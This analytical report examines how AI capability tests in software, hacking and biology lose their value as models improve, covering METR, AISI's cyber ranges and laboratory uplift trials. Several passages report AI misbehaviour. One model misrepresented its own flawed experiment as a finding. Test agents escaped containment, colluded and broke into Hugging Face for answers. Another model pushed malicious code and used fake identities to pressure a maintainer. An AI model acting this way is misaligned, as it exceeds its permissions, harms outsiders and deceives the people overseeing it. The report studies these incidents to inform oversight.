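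Another objection is that the tasks are too unlike ordinary work. They are self-contained and have clear goals so that a program can score them, while ordinary work involves other people, unclear goals and knowledge of earlier events. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam made the projections by converting scores on a different index into METR horizons, so the conversion may explain part of the gap.

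METR accepts much of this. It says it keeps the tasks self-contained to be fair to both people and models. It also says that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of an automatic check scoring it. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The November update also tested judgment directly. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. This suggests that METR cannot yet leave the design of replacement tests to the models. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tasks but said that much more work was needed.

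The human timings are also uncertain. METR says its contractors probably take longer than an expert would in their own job, because they start without any background, and it advises readers to think of a new employee or a freelancer. It estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. In the January suite, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. Random errors like these tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. When METR tried capping every task at eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%. ErnestScribbler found that METR also underestimates horizons by ignoring failed human attempts, and that counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

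Nguyen and Fithian question whether the time a task takes humans is an even scale of difficulty. They found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

### Paid projects and office work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects in 23 fields that clients had paid freelancers to do. Human judges decide whether the agent's result on each project is at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent meets that standard. The test uses neither human timings nor automatic scoring.

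In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on the index, which left plenty of room to measure improvement. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index still separates leading models well, but it gives no credit for partial work, so an agent that does nine tenths of an animation properly scores the same as one that submits an empty file.

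Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work and gave partial credit. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders mark the output by hand against a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

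*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Grading by hand revealed a difference that the index did not show, but it took far more work than an automatic test.

No model passed the test, partly because of how Epoch maintains it. In the October round, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If Epoch drops each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that no model can do.

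Fable 5.2 matched professionals on two fifths of the freelance projects and met an employee's standard on none of Epoch's tasks. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and pick up a house style from examples, whereas a freelancer usually gets a written brief. The pass marks also differ, since work can be as good as one freelancer's and still miss a point on a rubric. For a safety regulator, failure by either standard is weak evidence that a model is harmless. A criminal who wants software for a fraud may accept work that Epoch would fail, or may know enough to fix the mistakes.

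## Britain's tests of AI hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. Like METR, it has had to write longer and harder tests as models finished the earlier ones. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It often tests models before launch but has no power to block a release. Its findings help the government prepare, and they inform the advice that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives British organisations.

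AISI is therefore useful for studying how in-house test design helps a government that wants to be well informed, but it offers little evidence of how such a body would cope if a company's release depended on the result.

### Short tasks at four levels

AISI's narrow suite consists of self-contained tasks that each test a particular skill. For example, the model may have to find and exploit a weakness in a small practice system, or break weak cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of these tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. A technical person with little knowledge of security could typically solve 18. Another 25 require one to three years of experience in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI uses the 70 to compare new models with old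 ones, so it probably added the other 26 later.

A range of difficulty levels helps a test suite last, because the hard tasks can still separate models that have mastered the easy ones. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%. These models still had room to improve at the top level, though it is a small part of the suite. In the 70-task version, one expert task accounts for 12.5 points of the expert score, so the 2.8-point gap between the last two models means very little.

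### Doubling times and a cap on tokens

AISI also uses the narrow suite to estimate time horizons, much as METR does, but at a success rate of 80%. Over a third of the task times come from timing experts, and the rest are experts' estimates. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

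By a rough calculation, getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost two years with a doubling every 4.7 months. But Mythos Preview arrived about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking at the time. AISI does not know whether the two new models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

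The earlier trend was fairly reliable. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI calculates from METR's results that horizons on software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period. The estimates for the newest models are much less reliable. They depend on six long tasks, for which AISI has only a few human timings, and the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

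AISI can calculate these horizons only because it limits the models. It stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and gives them only simple software. Without the token cap, AISI has the same problem as METR, because models succeed so often even on the longest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time with the cap, and it also solved the sixth every time without it.

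The token cap makes sense for measuring a trend, because every model gets the same allowance. But it makes the horizon a bad guide to danger, because attackers can use as many tokens as they are willing to pay for. A new model can also get a longer horizon just by using fewer tokens, even if the old model could do the same tasks with more. A government that wrote AISI's horizon into a rule would have to include the cap too, and would then be regulating models by their performance under a limit that attackers don't face.

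### The Last Ones

A real break-in involves many steps, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network of about twenty machines, and the model has to obtain sensitive data from a protected internal database. The route takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says are grouped into nine milestones. AISI planted the weaknesses along the route, and nobody defends the network.

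The steps make the range more informative than a test with a single pass mark because they show how far a model got before it failed. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens each, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, 9.8. Raising the allowance to 100 million tokens, which takes no skill from the person running the model, improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of the benefit levelling off.

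The best single run reached step 22, more than two thirds of the way through the steps. The study estimates that an expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps and about 14 for the whole attack, so most of the work remained. A later AISI post puts the whole attack at roughly 20 hours, so these estimates are uncertain.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, that improvement could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The best models in the earlier study had averaged fewer than 1.5 of Cooling Tower's seven steps.

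The newer version of Mythos Preview was not a separate release. AISI points out that a later iteration of an existing model can change estimates of AI hacking ability as much as a new model can. A government body that tested each model only once, just before launch, could therefore have an outdated result even if its test was still good.

### Old tests and models that anyone can download

The narrow suite and The Last Ones are still useful for testing weaker models. In the summer of 2026 AISI used both to measure how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the models that companies keep on their own servers. Safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove, and its developer cannot withdraw it.

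GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested by then, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since it indicates how soon today's most dangerous abilities may be available to everybody. AISI made the estimate before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview, and warns that it does not predict whether the next open-weight models will catch up as fast.

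AISI also reports on individual models, sometimes with other governments. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

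### Zero Energy

After models completed both ranges, AISI built harder ones. Its hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The work took five months.

Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in having no planted route. AISI had built a solution into the earlier range. The builders of Zero Energy tried to leave no way in, following standard defensive practice and having experts review the network's security. They gave the models the goal of taking administrative control of the research part of the network, with no hints about how to do it.

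The figures below come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

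A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that several headlines compared the five hours the model took to pass the test with the five months people had needed to build it.

After twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be very high for an attacker.

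Zero Energy was saturated for the two newest models the first time AISI used it, if success is the only measure. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and two fifths of the money that the other model did, so time and cost still distinguish them. The range also sharply distinguishes both from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July and which did not succeed. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

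AISI was surprised by both the success of the two Astra models and the way they worked. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges. The difference may be partly due to the ranges, because a planted route gives a model less reason to do original research.

It is unclear how wrong AISI's forecast was. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until the following year. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so by Narayan's account the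 forecast may have been off by as little as seven weeks, though de Zoete's words suggest a larger error.

### How much the result proves

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop its models from helping with attacks. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, including for someone who steals it or gets round the safeguards, but it doesn't show what a member of the public can get from the released version. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier security work and extra vetting for customers who want wider access.

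Automated protection was running on the network's machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. A typical run lasted fifteen hours, and in that time a real company's security team might notice strange activity and shut the attacker out. The test therefore cannot show whether the models would avoid detection or keep their access if somebody were looking for them.

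There is some evidence that they would find this harder. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its own hacking tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the two models scored almost the same on evasion, 52% and 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra was better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. So the newer model may have hardly improved at evasion, the ability that Zero Energy leaves out.

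AISI meant the models to start outside the protected network, but a configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than it intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but AISI says they in effect started like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result therefore does not show that the models broke in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

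The mistake affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because that range also starts after the attacker has got into the network. The two still differ mainly in that Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder but cannot quantify the difference.

The simulated network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. This could help or hinder an attacker, who has less to search but fewer chances to find a neglected machine or a careless employee. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not run well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest software updates. Both probably made the attack easier.

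Other choices in the test setup probably made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz reports that better supporting software, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could have improved the results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for what these models can do on this network. The findings don't establish a minimum for real attacks on defended companies, because the test did not measure those.

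Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, concluding that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the targets were different and the foothold may have helped the models in AISI's test. But "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so a regulator that used the word in a rule would have to specify which network it meant.

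Under OpenAI's safety policy, one way for a model to reach the top level of cyber risk, "Critical", is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule this out, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch on 17 November. AISI says its results support the rating for both models.

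### What the older tests would have shown

If a government body had kept using the kind of hacking test common in 2024, made up of short, separate tasks, it would have reported in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 solved about 71% of expert-level tasks and its predecessor about 52%. Ministers would have learned that models were getting better at difficult security puzzles but still failed more than a quarter of them. They would have missed that one of these models could now take over a small company's network without help.

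By the autumn, the old tests would have been even less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol already did well on a set of short individual challenges from Irregular. It scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. A body with only these results would have reported a modest improvement from Sol to Astra. On Zero Energy, however, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

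Both models scored too high on the older tests for a regulator to clear them, so those tests would not have given false reassurance. But the regulator would have had to give much the same warning about Sol as about Astra, and officials who hear the same warning about every model have little reason to act on an important one.

People in the industry had noticed the problem well before AISI published its result. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin says his firm had concluded by the end of 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-run attack testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but the scores above fit his description.

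A body that had moved on to The Last Ones and stopped there would have done better. It would have known since April that a model could take over a weakly defended network, but it couldn't have found out whether stronger defences would stop the next model.

### What AISI gained by writing its own tests

Because AISI owned its ranges, it could build new tests once models had passed the old ones. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI could build a range to find out whether the model could do the same where nobody had planted a route. It could also run old models on its tests, which gave it a record from GPT-4o onwards. Having watched earlier models on earlier ranges, it could recognise that the Astra models were working in a new way.

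It is harder to say that a government had to do this itself. Irregular released a harder hacking benchmark in June 2026, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical two weeks before AISI published anything about it. A government that read both would have known that something important had changed. AISI added a test that came from neither the developer nor a company that developers hire, and a public account of the test's weaknesses. SpecterOps helped to build that test, Zero Energy, so the case supports having a government body that can decide what a test should measure and judge the result, but it does not settle how much of the test that body's own staff must build.

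Writing its own tests did not keep AISI ahead of the models. Thesis9 reports that it has revised its forecasts upwards repeatedly this year. Some of the difficulty is that tests take time to build. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they slightly more than double during a five-month project, and if they double every three months, they more than triple. A range that is just beyond the best model when work begins will be too easy by the time it is finished. AISI therefore has to design tests that are well beyond current models' abilities, with little evidence about what future models will find hard.

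A range that new models solve right away can still show when models gained an ability, as long as an older model fails it. AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could tell that the jump came between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Testing only the newest model would have shown that the ability existed, but not whether it was new. If a testing body expects new models to keep solving its tests, keeping older models available for comparison may therefore be almost as useful as making the next range harder.

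AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges and to run other developers' models on the Zero Energy range. Until it runs those models, nobody can use Zero Energy to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's or Google's.

The result led to action, but not by a regulator. On the day AISI published it, the NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urged organisations to reassess their defences. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra, four days after AISI's test ended and two weeks before the result was published. OpenAI itself had decided to release the model and chosen the safeguards.

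## Biology and chemistry tests that could no longer clear a model

A hacking test can come close to a real attack, because both take place on a computer. Nobody can let a model try to make a biological weapon, and the model would need a person to do the laboratory work anyway. Testers have therefore mostly used written questions as rule-out tests. A model that knows less than a trained biologist is unlikely to be much help to an untrained person trying to do a biologist's work.

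METR (2026) says that companies could rely on this reasoning until recently. But in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could seriously help a novice cause harm. Such a model would pass a written virology exam 98% of the time. Harmless models used to fail, but they have learned so much biology that 90% of them now pass too. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the regulator's estimate from 10% to only 11%. A failure would still lower it to about 2%, but frontier models hardly ever fail, so the exam usually leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

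### AISI's expert baselines

AISI wrote two private tests, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, a model first beat the biology experts at the beginning of 2024. In 2022 models scored about 40% below the experts, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above them. That works out to roughly 23% and 61% of the questions answered correctly. AISI gives no separate date for chemistry, but describes models as quickly catching up in 2025.

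A score of 61% on the biology set still left room for improvement, and the set could still rank models. But if the experts' score of 38% is the dividing line, the set had stopped working as a rule-out test more than a year earlier. That line is only a convention, since nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at that score.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the help a researcher can give in a laboratory. AISI therefore also tests skills closer to laboratory work, but models soon reached the marks it had set for those tests too.

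| AISI test | Mark to beat | When a model first did so |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% (experts) | early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting questions | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry (experts) | mid-2024 |
| Writing a laboratory protocol | 5 out of 10 on a feasibility scale | late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks (experts) | mid-2025 |

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. On AISI's scale, a protocol that scores below five is missing something essential. Language models assign the scores, and AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid.

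AISI also asked people without expertise to write protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds exaggerate the difference a little. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. This is good evidence that AI helps people write instructions, but it does not show that they could follow them.

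### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It had been able to rule out that need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also tightened its protection against theft of the model.

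Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company has not determined that the model is far enough below it. Under this rule, an outdated test leads to safeguards that may be stricter than necessary, instead of letting a dangerous model through. The rule also gives the company a reason to pay for better tests, because only a convincing test can justify removing the safeguards. But Anthropic wrote the rule and can change it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company was preparing for models it expected to release soon.

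OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI argued that recent improvements each looked minor but could together bring a model over the threshold.

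OpenAI's own tests gave conflicting results. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, every model, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faults in published laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3 on those questions, just above the scientists' median. The score fell after the company did more to remove contamination, which here includes answers a model can look up online. On a third test, about knowledge that is hard to find in writing, the models scored above 63%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile, but not above the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

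If a rule had cleared any model "below expert level", the regulator's decision on ChatGPT agent would therefore have depended on which test it used and which experts' score it chose as the baseline.

Fortune (2025) reports that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording when it released GPT-5 that August.

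### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps untrained people in a biology laboratory began about a month after Anthropic's decision. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

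The participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together represent the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rate they saw in the group without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling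 of the odds.

The other results mostly favour AI, but modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

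Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% success with AI and 12% without. Novices did much worse than expected, even with AI. METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

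Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, though the results do not distinguish between the models. The results suggest that the written tests had made mid-2025 models look more useful to novices than they were. But Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide how to release Opus 4. They warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models and more practised users might do better.

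AISI reports more positive results from its internal studies, in which novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used AI more were more likely to succeed, but AISI gives no figures, and the link may arise because keen participants both use AI more and work harder. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

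### Whether hands-on skill is the real obstacle

Many critics of written tests say the tests overstate the danger, because a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually learned through practice. The trial supports this view. Even with a laboratory and materials provided, 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Seven outside experts who examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgment. They added that the model's mistakes could set back even somewhat experienced people by months.

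Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but need years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgment is a serious barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse do not require it.

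The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. However, very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so people who can learn each basic technique may still be unable to carry out a long procedure.

Wrong advice from the models was another obstacle, which better models can remove. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task that starts with choosing materials, a step people can do entirely on a computer. They found that only 29 participants had used the right materials and the right method. Twelve finished the task, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%. The original analysis implied a rate of 21% because it counted all 56 participants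 who had requested the right materials, including many who had also requested wrong ones and then used them. That lower rate made the laboratory work look like the main problem.

The 29 may also have been more capable than the others, in which case 41% is too high for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect future trials to find a larger benefit, but only a new trial can confirm this. Both replies come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes virology tests for AI models and so has some interest in defending them.

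The objection is also weaker for people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people who have studied basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It also cites a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The Active Site trial tested only novices. It also supplied the materials, so it cannot show how much of an obstacle getting them would be.

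Even if the critics are right, regulators cannot go back to using the old exams to clear models. A regulator who calls a model safe because its users lack skill needs evidence about those users, and the exams test only the model.

### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had gone from being unable to rule out the danger to judging that it existed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not meet the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

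Safety tests therefore now have to show that a model cannot substitute for top experts, where before they had to show that it could not help novices. Exams that ordinary specialists can pass are of little use for this. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to the company's policy.

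Precautionary safeguards also hinder legitimate researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they stopped too much harmless work. It kept the blocks on sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of its newest model still has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply to use the version with fewer safeguards.

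### Why replacement tests are slow

The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, find a suitable laboratory and recruit people who could come in five days a week for eight weeks. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

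METR does not think money is the main problem, since it estimates that LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions, cost $2.9 million. It thinks people who can organise such trials are in shorter supply. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model in the same trial is cheap. A permanent team could therefore work faster than one that starts from nothing. The team need not belong to a regulator. Active Site, for example, is independent, and its funders include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

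The newer threshold calls for trials with experts, which will be harder to run. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. These trials also need closer oversight because they could produce dangerous knowledge.

Secrecy causes further delay. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, so outside scientists cannot look for faults in them the way engineers did with SWE-bench Pro. Active Site needed approval from a board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts before publishing.

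Tests that need no laboratory are quicker to run. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw results from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than an exam is, and a tester can repeat them on every new model. But they don't measure what a person can do with the model's help.

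METR proposes using both kinds of test, with trials about every six months to check how reliable the quicker tests are. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can still tighten its safeguards, though a few months late. This works only if the model stays on the developer's servers, so it does not work for open-weight models.

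## Tests that models recognise or act outside

Testers can update a test's content with harder questions and laboratory trials. They also have to choose its setting: which computers the model can reach, whether it has internet access, which safeguards are on, and what the model is told about the setup. A setting that was safe and informative with one generation of models may be neither with the next. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had acted on outsiders' real computer systems during tests.

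### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. The company had weakened the protections that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, because it wanted to know how good they were at hacking before choosing safeguards for release. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but models could install software through an internal service.

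OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models, chiefly a research model the company never meant to release, found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. Agents that should have worked separately began to leave messages for one another. Some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

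Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to Taylor. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

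OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and withdrew the research model from use. It also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

The difficulty of the test contributed to the break-in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the suite but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Unsolved tasks leave room to measure improvement in more capable models, but an agent that works on one for a long time may start looking for the answer outside the test.

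### AISI's open internet connection

In July, AISI tried out a new cyber range by comparing it with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total, with the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. It gave the models open internet access because human attackers have it.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being watchful.

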